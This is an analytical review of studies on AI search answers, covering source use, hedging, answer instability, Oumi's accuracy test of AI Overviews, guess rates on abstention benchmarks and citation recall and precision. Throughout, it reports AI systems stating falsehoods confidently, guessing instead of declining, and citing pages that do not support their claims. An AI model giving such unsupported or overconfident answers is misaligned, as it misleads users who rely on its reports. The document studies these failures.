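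Studies disagree less about how often overviews cite sites from outside the ordinary results. In the overviews Xu and colleagues studied, an average of 29.8% of the cited sites did not appear on the first page of results. These sites had slightly higher credibility scores than the other cited sites, and far fewer of them were social platforms. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* found that 27% of the sites in overviews were not among the top 100 results. Query fan-out probably accounts for much of this, since a page that ranks poorly for the user's question may rank well for one of the extra searches. Even so, Google describes overviews as backed by "top web results", and few users would take that to include sites from outside the top 100.

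### Pages written by other AI systems

Some of the cited pages were written by a language model. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through their public websites. The four engines cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated, flagged about 16% of those 19,154 pages.

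Copilot had the highest rate, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. ChatGPT's figure seems to be a share of all the pages it cited, including those the researchers could not read, so its true rate may be no lower than Perplexity's. Health had the highest share of the three topics.

The estimate depends heavily on the detector. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 newly generated ones, but it did not flag 31% of 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages among those cited, their true share would be about 23%. This is a rough guide, because people may have written some of the 105 articles.

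An AI-generated page can be accurate, and the label "AI-generated" covers very different kinds of pages. Pangram flagged pages on a US government archive of medical papers, where some authors may have used a model to polish their English. It also flagged 28 pages from factually.co, a site that describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and acknowledges that "Accuracy is hard." When an answer engine cites a page like that, one model is summarising another's output. A reader who follows the link will find the same claim and may think a person has confirmed it.

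The pages flagged as AI-generated mostly came from obscure sites. The 25 most cited websites received 24% of all citations but accounted for only 3% of the AI-generated pages. An engine that cites a wider range of small sites may therefore cite more AI-generated pages, unless it checks for them. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not run the same questions through an ordinary search engine, so their audit cannot show whether answer engines cite AI-generated pages more often than Google lists them.

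### Cited but little used

A page can appear in the list of sources and contribute almost nothing to the answer. To measure this, Huang and colleagues took 1,100 queries for each system and had GPT-4o-mini split the answers into atomic claims. They split every cited page into passages of about 100 words and used a second model to estimate the probability that each passage supported each claim. They took the highest probability among the page's passages for each claim, then averaged these over the claims to get the page's coverage. A page with a coverage of 0.8 supports roughly four-fifths of the answer.

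Equal Coverage measures how evenly an answer's sources support it. If an answer cites K pages with coverage p₁ to p_K, and their mean is m, then:

Equal Coverage = (|p₁ − m| + |p₂ − m| + … + |p_K − m|) ÷ K

Suppose an answer about weedkillers cites a university's advice page, a gardening magazine and a forum thread, with coverage of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5. The pages differ from it by 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the score is 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2. Despite the name, a lower score means more equal coverage. A score of 0 means that every page supports the answer to the same degree, even if that degree is small, so three pages with coverage of 0.1 each would also score 0.

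AI Overviews scored 0.177 and GPT-4o-mini with search scored 0.164, where a higher score suggests less even use of sources. Much of this difference may come from the questions, because Google produces overviews for only some queries. On the 338 queries for which both systems had a score, the scores were 0.166 and 0.159, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Even on those 338 queries, average coverage was lower for overviews (0.440) than for GPT-4o-mini (0.500). Huang and colleagues take this to mean that overviews capture less of what their sources contain. Their calculation does not quite show that, because it measures how much of the answer a page supports, not how much of the page's content appears in the answer. In this part of the study, overviews cited an average of 5.0 pages and GPT-4o-mini cited 2.7. If different pages support different claims, an answer that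 cites more pages will have lower average coverage.

A second measure, Coverage Parity, tests whether an engine regularly favours certain types of page. For each type, the researchers calculated how far its coverage was, on average, above or below the mean for the same answer. They then ignored the plus and minus signs and averaged over the types. In AI Overviews, short pages were 17.7 points below the mean, medium ones 1.5 above and long ones 4.6 above, so the Coverage Parity for length is (17.7 + 1.5 + 4.6) ÷ 3 = 7.9 points, or 0.079. As with Equal Coverage, a lower score is better. The separate gaps are more informative than the combined score:

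| Type of cited page | GPT-4o-mini with search | Perplexity | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +9.6 | +5.4 |
| Government | −4.2 | −4.6 | −3.5 |
| Social media and forums | Too few to measure | Too few to measure | −22.1 |
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −10.1 | −13.8 |
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −14.4 | −17.7 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +5.0 | +4.6 |
| First in the list of sources | +1.5 | +12.8 | +3.2 |

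An overview that links to social media or a forum such as Reddit can seem to draw on people's experiences, even though nearly all of its text matches other sources better. Engines cite Wikipedia often, and its pages support more of the answer than the average source does.

The method produces some of these gaps. A long page has more passages, so one of them is more likely to match a claim. When Huang and colleagues averaged over a page's passages instead of taking the best one, the shortfall for short pages in a smaller sample of overviews fell from 21.7 points to 1.1. They do not report the same check for forums, where many threads are short. The forum figure also matches the one for Reddit alone, so it may be weak evidence about other platforms.

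Low coverage is not always a fault, because a thread may repeat what better sources explain more clearly or be full of jokes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot show whether a page deserved more weight. To find out what an answer left out, someone would have to list the claims on each page and check which ones appear in the answer.

### Fewer signs of doubt

Searching the web also made the answers sound less cautious. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's text without search and 1.5% with it. In AI Overviews the share was 1.0%. Readers may take the lack of such words as a sign that the information is reliable.

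The drop looks different when the length of the answers is taken into account. Multiplying each share by the average word count gives a rough number of tentative words per answer:

| System | Tentative words, share of text | Average length in words | Tentative words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without search | 2.5% | 87 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini with search | 1.5% | 140 | 2.1 |
| Perplexity | 2.2% | 190 | 4.1 |
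| AI Overviews | 1.0% | 83 | 0.8 |

GPT-4o-mini used about as many tentative words with search as without it, but its answers were longer with search, so those words made up a smaller share of the text. Google's AI Overviews contained fewer tentative words, but they come from a different model and Google shows them only for some queries, so the 60% figure does not isolate the effect of search. Perplexity's answers were almost as tentative as those GPT-4o-mini wrote without search, so search does not necessarily make answers sound more certain.

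Huang and colleagues say that search removes hedging while preserving confident language, but in their counts words of certainty such as "always" and "never" also declined, by about 30% with search and 50% in overviews. Hedging declined somewhat more, so the ratio of certain words to hedges rose.

Less hedging can also be justified, for example when a model has just found a song's release date on a reliable page. The researchers suggest that answers sound more certain than their sources warrant, but they compared the answers with other answers, not with the wording of the cited pages. Testing this would require finding claims that the sources hedge and checking whether the answers hedge them too.

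The OpenAI results all come from GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model that the researchers accessed through OpenAI's developer interface. The queries are mostly factual and date from around 2018. Newer models may choose and use sources quite differently, so the figures are better evidence that engines differ than of how ChatGPT behaves today.

### Whether different sources make a narrower answer

An engine could use different sources and still give people much the same information. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* tested this by using a language model to identify the main concepts in the systems' combined results for each query, then counting how many each system mentioned. Google's ordinary results, judged by their titles and snippets, covered 78% of the concepts. The generative systems covered between 71% and 78%, so on average their coverage was hardly narrower.

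However, only 60% to 68% of the concepts overlapped between a generative system and the ordinary results. On the queries where the systems agreed least, ordinary search covered 67% of the concepts, compared with 55% for AI Overviews. These queries were often vague or ambiguous, such as "what is an example of inequality?" A short answer tends to cover only one meaning, while a list of results can include one page about income and another about algebra.

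*The Rise of AI Search* found less variety in overviews than in ordinary results on every topic. It measured variety as the average difference in meaning between the sentences or bullet points in an overview, and between the snippets in the ordinary results. The researchers reworded a quarter of the sample to rule out writing style as the cause, and the gap remained. But sentences in one coherent answer should be closer in meaning than snippets from ten unrelated pages. An advertisement for lawnmowers would also add variety to a page of results about weedkillers without adding a viewpoint. Neither study counted viewpoints directly, so neither shows whether overviews leave out more of them.

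Yes-or-no questions come closer to such a test. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* used real ones, such as whether it is now rare for K-pop songs to have titles entirely in Korean. The generative systems gave a clear yes or no 74% of the time and a mixed answer 26% of the time. In ordinary search, all ten results supported the same answer for only 16% of the questions. The researchers conclude that a single answer hides disagreement that a list of results would show.

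The contrast is real but probably exaggerated. Ten results will seldom all agree, even when the answer is clear. If each had an 83% chance of supporting the same answer, all ten would do so only about 16% of the time. A "mixed" snippet may also simply not address the question. A fairer comparison would measure how often a substantial minority of the results disagreed with the generated answer.

### Asking the same question again

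The sources in an overview change quickly. When the same team repeated its searches after about two months, 18% of the pages cited in either set of overviews appeared in both, compared with 45% for ordinary results. The range of concepts stayed largely stable, which suggests that many pages can support much the same answer.

Small edits to a query can also change which sources an overview uses, even when the meaning stays the same. Grossman and colleagues made edits such as adding a question mark or changing "what is" to "what's". On a scale where 1 means identical lists of sources, the similarity between two overviews fell from 0.69 for an exact repeat to 0.49 after an edit. For ordinary search results, it fell from 0.86 to 0.74.

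This makes an answer bubble less closed than the name implies, because someone who repeats a question may see new sources, though users have little reason to ask again if the first answer looks complete. Huang and colleagues collected each answer only once, so some of the differences they found for individual queries would also appear between two runs of the same engine. Random variation is unlikely to explain the broad patterns over thousands of queries, such as how rarely GPT-4o-mini used forums as sources.

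Sometimes the conclusion changes along with the sources. In the test with yes-or-no questions, between 11% and 17% of overviews switched between yes, no and mixed within five minutes, as did 27% of the answers from Perplexity's Sonar. When the question was whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, the first overview answered no and another answered yes five minutes later.

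## False and invented statements in answers

When two AI Overviews disagree about whether Soria borders Navarre, one of them must be false, even though the engine searched the web before writing each one. Searching makes false statements less common because the model can take an answer from a page instead of remembering it. But the engine still has to find the right page, the page has to be correct, and the model has to report it accurately.

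Two figures give a rough idea of how much searching helps. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked alone, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald. The article also reports that AI Overviews running on Gemini 3 were wrong 9% of the time in a test by the startup Oumi. These figures suggest that search removed about two-thirds of the errors, but the two tests may not have used the same questions, and the overviews were probably running on a smaller version of the model, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes.

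### How falsehoods get into an answer

In late 2025 a data analyst in Toronto saw a headline implying that the wrestler Hulk Hogan was dead, and asked Google when he had died. The AI overview answered, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." Just below it was a Daily Mail article about his death, which had happened that July. The most likely explanation is that the model received no page that settled the question, or did not use the one it had, and relied on what it had learned in training, which may have ended before Hogan died. Only Google could confirm this, since outsiders cannot see what text the model received.

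Sometimes the engine finds pages on the right subject but none that gives a clear answer. The Times asked when Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum, and the overview gave 1987. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, and a Jamaican newspaper reported it the next day. The overview instead cited a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that did not mention the opening, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. The wrong year may have come from Wikipedia or from the model's training. It would have been better to tell the reader that the sources disagreed.

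Pages can also be false, and the model may fail to detect this. In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, one overview included advice to add glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The advice apparently came from an old Reddit joke. A person reading the thread would have recognised the humour, but the overview repeated the advice without that context.

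Deliberate falsehoods are more dangerous. In August 2026 federal prosecutors in Oregon charged two men with defrauding at least 26 women of about $1.3 million. One of them often posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon's *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (2026), which notes that the charges are only accusations. Some of the women became suspicious and followed the usual advice to check, looking him up online. Search engines and AI occasionally identified him as a 49ers player, according to a court document quoted in Dupré's *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (2026). He also shared a screenshot of an AI Overview that described him as one of the team's wide receivers. Because the document mentions search engines as well as AI, a list of links might have misled some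 of the women too.

A model can misread a correct page and give a wrong answer. Google was asked which river lies to the west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. It found a suitable tourism website but named the Neuse River, although the site gave the Little River. Google was also asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the organisation's list of 165 members, which included Ma, but answered that there was no record of his induction. The engine may have passed the model only part of the list. Models can also confuse two people with the same name and attach a fact from a page about one to the other.

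Xu and colleagues split their 7,583 overviews into 98,098 atomic claims and found that 2,609 of them conflicted with a page the overview itself cited, as in the Artemis II example. That is 2.7% of claims, but about one conflict for every three overviews. A conflict does not prove that the overview is wrong, because the cited page may be out of date.

A false premise in the question can also mislead the model. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC technology podcast, published a spoof article in which he won a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. The next day he searched for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists, and Google put him first in a list of about six. The question assumed that tech journalists compete at eating hot dogs. Google should have answered that no such ranking exists, but it based its answer on a page that fitted the premise.

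Google told the Times that its AI features use the same protections as ordinary search, which keep out most spam, and that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". The point about unrealistic searches is fair for the hot dog example but weaker for the Oregon case, because looking up a new partner's name and job is a normal thing to do.

In several of these cases the engine would have done better to give no answer, a complaint that Venkit and colleagues' participants also made.

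### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

Individual cases show how errors arise but not how common they are. The best-known attempt to count errors is a test that Oumi ran at the Times's request. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes it in the most detail. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with one known answer. It ran the test in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

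An automated browser typed each question into Google. If no overview appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. The program then took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and downloaded the cited pages. Many of Google's citations point to a particular passage on a page. Oumi kept an overview only if all its citations did this and Oumi could find every cited passage.

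Two models then graded each overview. OpenAI's GPT-5 checked whether it was correct by comparing it with the known answer. Oumi's model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. Oumi's method is stricter than that of Xu and colleagues, which looked for support anywhere on the cited pages. This is one reason Oumi found 33% of claims unsupported, while Xu and colleagues found 11%.

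Accuracy rose from 85% in October to 91% in February. Webb gives a breakdown of the February results, and a comparison of the two rounds on 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews both times:

| Result | February, 1,609 overviews | October, 158 matched questions | February, same 158 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 39% | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 52% | 37% | 56% |
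| Incorrect | 9% | 11% | 6% |

Each percentage is a share of all the overviews in its column. The Times, The Decoder and Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* report the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers. By Webb's figures, those shares would be about 42% and 60%, which is a similar increase.

On the matched questions, the number of wrong answers fell from about 17 to about 9, a small enough change that chance could explain it. The number of correct answers with an unsupported claim rose from about 58 to about 88, which chance is unlikely to explain. The change of model is one possible cause, but Google's index and its choice of passages may also have changed over those four months. Longer overviews would also have raised this second number, since one unsupported claim stops an overview from counting as fully supported.

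Oumi's detailed February results cover only 1,609 overviews, or 37% of the 4,326 searches that news reports usually say it analysed. The other searches produced no overview or had citations that Oumi could not use. If Google shows overviews mostly when it has high confidence in them, the repeated attempts may also have brought in some that it would usually have withheld, making overviews look less accurate than they are.

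Other features of the test make the overviews look more accurate. Oumi judged only the answer to the question, and overviews usually say more than that. One gave the right age at death for the baseball pitcher Dick Drago but the wrong date of death, and would count as correct if judged on his age alone. The share of overviews containing a false statement is therefore probably higher than 9%. OpenAI has also published the questions with their answers, so Gemini's training data may include some of them.

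Among the 5,380 sources cited in the overviews, Facebook was the second most cited site and Reddit the fourth. Facebook was cited in 5% of the correct overviews and 7% of the wrong ones, which is weak evidence that it causes errors. If those figures refer to the February sample, 7% of the wrong overviews would be about ten.

### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

Google said the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and does not reflect what people search for. He said Google prefers its own version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has fact-checked answers.

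Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points, and asks whether a test of Google's product needs to use Google's own questions. That doubt is reasonable, but three points matter a lot when the error rate is only 9%. If 3% of the expected answers were wrong, and overviews answered those questions correctly, a third of the errors that Oumi counted would be correct answers.

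Oumi's reply does not address the second objection. SimpleQA's questions are harder than most, because OpenAI kept only those that at least one AI model had got wrong. But they are easier than many real searches in one way, since each has a short, definite answer that somebody has written down. "How do I fix a lawn that's full of weeds?" has no such answer, and an overview could get it wrong in ways that SimpleQA cannot measure. The 9% is best read as the error rate on obscure facts. The rate is probably lower for everyday facts, and nobody can infer the rate for advice from this test.

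Critics also asked how one AI system can grade another. Webb answers that people checked a small sample of the judges' decisions by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negative ones. Overviews in the February sample averaged three claims each, so 25 would contain about 75 claims, and a check that small could easily have missed an error rate of a few percent. It would probably have revealed a judge that was badly wrong, and small judging errors could not account for a third of all claims.

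Oumi has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a platform for building custom AI models, including claim checkers like HallOumi, and Webb's post advertises the platform. This matters more for the support figures, which come from Oumi's own unreleased model and depend on what that model classifies as support. The accuracy figures come from another company's model, which was given the expected answers.

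A single accuracy figure for AI Overviews is a simplification because, as Digital Today notes, Google may use different models for different queries. The figure is also becoming outdated. In November 2026 Google began to offer Gemini 4 Carbon in AI Mode, though only to subscribers who pay at least $99.99 a month (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). Nobody seems to have repeated Oumi's test on that model.

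### Millions of errors an hour

The Times calculated that overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. TechSpot puts the number of wrong answers at more than 57 million an hour, which is a tenth of those searches. That would be right only if every search produced an overview, and most do not.

Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a lower estimate of up to 225 billion inaccurate answers a year, or about 600 million a day. He seems to have assumed an error rate of 9% and overviews on half of all searches, since those figures give exactly 225 billion.

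The estimate depends on how often overviews appear and how often they are wrong:

| Share of searches with an overview | Overviews per hour | Wrong per hour if 9% are wrong | Wrong per hour if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 571 million | 51 million | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 285 million | 26 million | 2.9 million |
| 13.7% | 78 million | 7.0 million | 0.8 million |

Xu and colleagues' rate of 13.7% is for trending searches and is probably too low for searches in general. The 9% figure is probably too high for everyday facts, so the two errors partly cancel out.

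Even with overviews on only 13.7% of searches, an error rate of 1.3% would produce about a million wrong answers an hour, so "millions an hour" is plausible. "Tens of millions" would require overviews on about a fifth of all searches and an error rate as high as on SimpleQA's difficult questions. That could be true, but Oumi's test does not establish it.

Large totals are a poor guide to the risk one person faces. Seven million wrong answers an hour is about 5 billion a month, spread over 2.5 billion monthly users. The average user would see about two a month, many of them about things that hardly matter.

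### Declining to answer

Many false statements would disappear if models declined to answer when they lacked the relevant knowledge. They guess instead, partly because of how developers test them. On most tests, a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer or no answer earns nothing, so a model that always guesses will score higher than one with the same knowledge that sometimes declines to answer. According to research cited in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), training a model to do well on such tests reinforces guessing.

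A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs p points, and declining scores 0. A model with a probability q of being right can expect this score from answering:

expected score = q − p × (1 − q)

Answering is worthwhile only if the expected score is above zero, which means that the model's chance of being right, q, must be greater than p ÷ (1 + p), where p is the penalty for a wrong answer. Without a penalty, any guess is worth making. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 9 points, which might suit a question about the dose of a medicine, it should be more than 90% sure.

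Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, set the penalty at 1 in their benchmark. They ask models difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and tell them that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per ton. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

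The benchmark also measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it cannot give the right answer. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate, but "guess rate" is a clearer name:

guess rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The guess rate is calculated only from the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are false. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a guess rate of 11%. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get 580 right. Of the other 420, it would get 11% wrong, or about 46, and decline or partly answer the rest.

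The same calculation for other models in October 2026 shows how much they differ:

| Model | Correct | Guess rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |

The 65% for Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its guess rate and its overall score of 48, which is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. A user who switched from Claude Opus 5.5 to Gemini 4 Carbon would get about 70 fewer right answers and about 130 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 questions. Switching is worthwhile unless a right answer helps much more than a wrong answer harms.

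OpenAI's models also guess often, and newer models do not always guess less. GPT-6 Astra had a guess rate of 50% in October. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports higher rates for its successors, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate on an earlier version of the benchmark had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

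OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed, according to Fortune (2026). That figure is so far below the other company's 50% that the two must be counting different things, so a hallucination rate means little without its definition.

The Artificial Analysis rates do not show how often ChatGPT or AI Overviews give false answers, because none of the models tested were searching the web. Jackson and colleagues gave the models no tools or background text, and Artificial Analysis lists the current 3,000-question version as a test without tools. A model with search could look up facts such as the energy content of coal coke and would seldom need to guess.

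They do suggest that a model which guesses when it has nothing to go on may also guess when the retrieved pages do not contain the answer, as probably happened with Hulk Hogan. The habit may also matter before the search, because some tools, including ChatGPT, search only for some questions. Jackson and colleagues argue that models which misjudge their own knowledge can skip a search they need. For that reason, they think a cautious model can be useful in systems that search even if it has little knowledge. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, answered only 16% of their questions correctly, but its guess rate was 26%, compared with 81% for the more knowledgeable GPT-5.

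A model that can decline to answer still needs knowledge. It may need to recognise an acronym before it can search for the right thing, and it would be useless if it declined every question.

Google has less to lose than a chatbot maker by declining to answer, because users still have the page of links when no overview appears. A chatbot that declines can offer at most some suggestions of where to look. Google could therefore require more confidence before showing an overview. The low guess rates of the Gemini 4 models may also help, but Grossman and colleagues found that overviews can behave quite differently from Gemini's own answers.

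### Whether ordinary search would do better

As The Decoder points out, Oumi did not test whether people would have found more correct answers from a list of links. Web pages contain errors too, and people misread them. A fair test would give the same questions to two groups, one with overviews and one without, and count each group's false answers.

In the cases reported by the Times, someone looking at a list of links would have seen the headline about Hogan's death. The pages that Google found for the questions about Yo-Yo Ma and Goldsboro contained the right answers, and a careful reader would probably have found them, though finding one name among 165 takes some patience. For the Marley museum, the links that Google cited would have left the reader unsure, which is better than being confidently wrong. But these cases give only hints, because reporters choose striking errors and leave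 out the times when an overview gave the right answer and a hurried reader would have picked a bad link.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct comparison in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. They examined both features for 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. Featured snippets are the older boxes in which Google quotes a passage from a single page. A snippet cannot contain an invented sentence, because its words come from the page, but it can quote a bad page or leave out something important. Google also chooses the snippet, so it differs from a list of results from which users choose for themselves.

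Newer tests of accuracy tend to cover one subject and require more than a single right answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), for example, graded medical overviews against physician-written criteria for completeness as well as accuracy. An answer that gives a correct dose but leaves out a dangerous drug interaction would pass a test like SimpleQA but could fail one like this.

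## Citations that do not support the text

A citation helps a reader check an answer only if the cited page contains the information in the answer. Someone who doubted the date that Google's overview gave for the opening of the Bob Marley museum could not have settled the question by opening the cited pages.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined citation recall and citation precision, two measures of whether citations support the text. The study applied both measures to four answer engines in February and March 2023, when such tools were new, and later studies have adapted them.

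### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer that has full support:

citation recall = statements that their own citations fully support ÷ statements that need support

Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement. A sentence needs support if it makes any claim about the outside world, even an obvious one like "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Remarks about the engine itself and questions to the user don't need support.

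Citation precision is the share of citations that do their job:

citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that support the whole of their statement. P is the number that support part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations support all of it together and none does so alone. Without P, an engine would lose credit for backing a statement with two pages that each support part of it.

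Here is an invented answer about lawns:

| Statement | Citations | What the pages support | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall grass shades out weed seedlings and keeps the soil moist. | 1, 2 | Page 1 supports the part about seedlings, page 2 the part about moisture | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Clover adds nitrogen to the soil. | 3, 4 | Page 3 supports it; page 4 is about honey | Yes | 1 of 2 |
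| Vinegar kills the leaves and roots of dandelions. | 5 | Page 5 supports only the part about leaves | No | 0 of 1 |
| Most weeds come back within a year. | None | Nothing | No | None |

Two of the four statements are fully supported, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Of the five citations (N = 5), page 3 fully supports a statement by itself (F = 1), and pages 1 and 2 fully support another together (P = 2), so precision is 3/5, or 60%. Page 5 is not counted in F or P because it supports only half of its statement and no other page supports the rest.

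An engine could raise its recall by citing every page it found for every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. If it cited a source only for the sentence it was surest of, its precision would be high and its recall low.

Thirty-four trained annotators judged each engine's answers to 1,450 queries. The queries included old Google searches, questions newly posted on Reddit, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. The annotators also rated how helpful each answer seemed.

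| Engine | Recall | Precision | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

On average, about half of the sentences were fully supported, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the text. YouChat often gave no citations, which greatly lowered the average recall (the share of sentences with full support). The other three engines averaged 65%.

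Recall was 63% for Google searches with a short factual answer and 44% for the All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that when no page answers the question directly, the engine writes the missing parts without support.

The engine with the most precise citations had the least helpful answers, and the one with the least precise citations had the most helpful. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and helpfulness, and conclude that responses that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. The averages in the table give the same correlation, so it seems to rest on four data points, one for each engine. It therefore doesn't show whether the more helpful answers from any one engine have worse citations.

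Their explanation is still plausible, because Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, and a copied sentence nearly always matches the page it came from. But a copied sentence may not answer the question. For example, in response to an All Souls question about whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from its sources.

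### Checking the claims in AI Overviews

Human annotators took about four minutes per answer, which is too slow for thousands of overviews. Xu and colleagues instead used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, and checked samples of its output by hand.

The model first split each overview into atomic claims, each stating one fact. It replaced pronouns with names so that every claim made sense alone, and dropped headings and repeats. An overview about the 2026 National Football League draft became 13 claims, including one that gave the date of the first round and another that said ABC would broadcast the draft.

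The model then received the numbered claims and the full text of every page the overview cited. It gave each claim one of five labels and quoted the evidence for its choice. The instructions included a warning about swapped values. For example, if a page lists the prices of two cars and the overview swaps them, both numbers appear on the page, but the claims are wrong.

Of the 98,098 claims, 98,020 came from overviews that the researchers could check:

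| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 6,840 | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count both clear and vague claims as consistent with the sources, and together these make up 89.0% of claims. The remaining 11.0% are unsupported, and most of them add something that no cited page mentions, like the claim about Coachella tickets on AXS.

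The label "vague" is sometimes applied too leniently. One overview said the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m., but a cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony. The claim was labelled vague and therefore counted as supported. If all vague claims were counted as unsupported, the share of unsupported claims would be 15.4%.

Two people checked the splitting on 1,379 claims from 100 overviews. They found only 24 faulty claims, but 273 facts that the model had missed. In the football example, no claim covers ESPN, which the overview named first among the broadcasters. Missed facts affect the overall rate only if they are more or less likely to be supported than the facts the model captured.

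To validate the labels, the same number of people judged 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with the model on 98. Both of the model's mistakes overstated the support for a claim, and it never labelled a supported claim as unsupported. This is good evidence that it flagged claims correctly, but weaker evidence that it passed them correctly, because people checked only 20 of almost 83,000 "clear" verdicts and found one wrong. If one in 20 of all the claims it passed had no support, the unsupported rate would be about 15%.

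The method could also overstate the rate of unsupported claims. The researchers did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, so a claim that came from one of them could look unsupported. They calculated that if such pages supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. That figure is too low, because a claim that one cited page contradicts is still in dispute even if a Facebook post agrees with it. Treating only the unmentioned claims in those overviews as supported gives a rate of about 6.7%.

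Live data also caused false alarms. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from a weather feed, and by the time the researchers downloaded the cited weather page, the numbers had changed. This is why only 48% of claims in the climate category counted as consistent. The category has only 128 overviews, so it probably adds less than one percentage point to the overall rate.

A more serious gap is that the model was told to skip advice, instructions and recommendations to the reader, so "Cut no more than a third of the blade" would not count as a claim. Questions that start with "how" bring up an overview more than four times out of five, and much of what they ask for is instructions. The 11% is therefore of little use for judging those answers.

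### Good sources do not guarantee support

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an overview's sources was largely independent of how well those sources supported its claims. Health overviews had the best support of any topic, at 94.8%, while sports overviews were near the average. Yet the sources for the two topics had almost the same credibility scores, 0.737 for health and 0.748 for sports.

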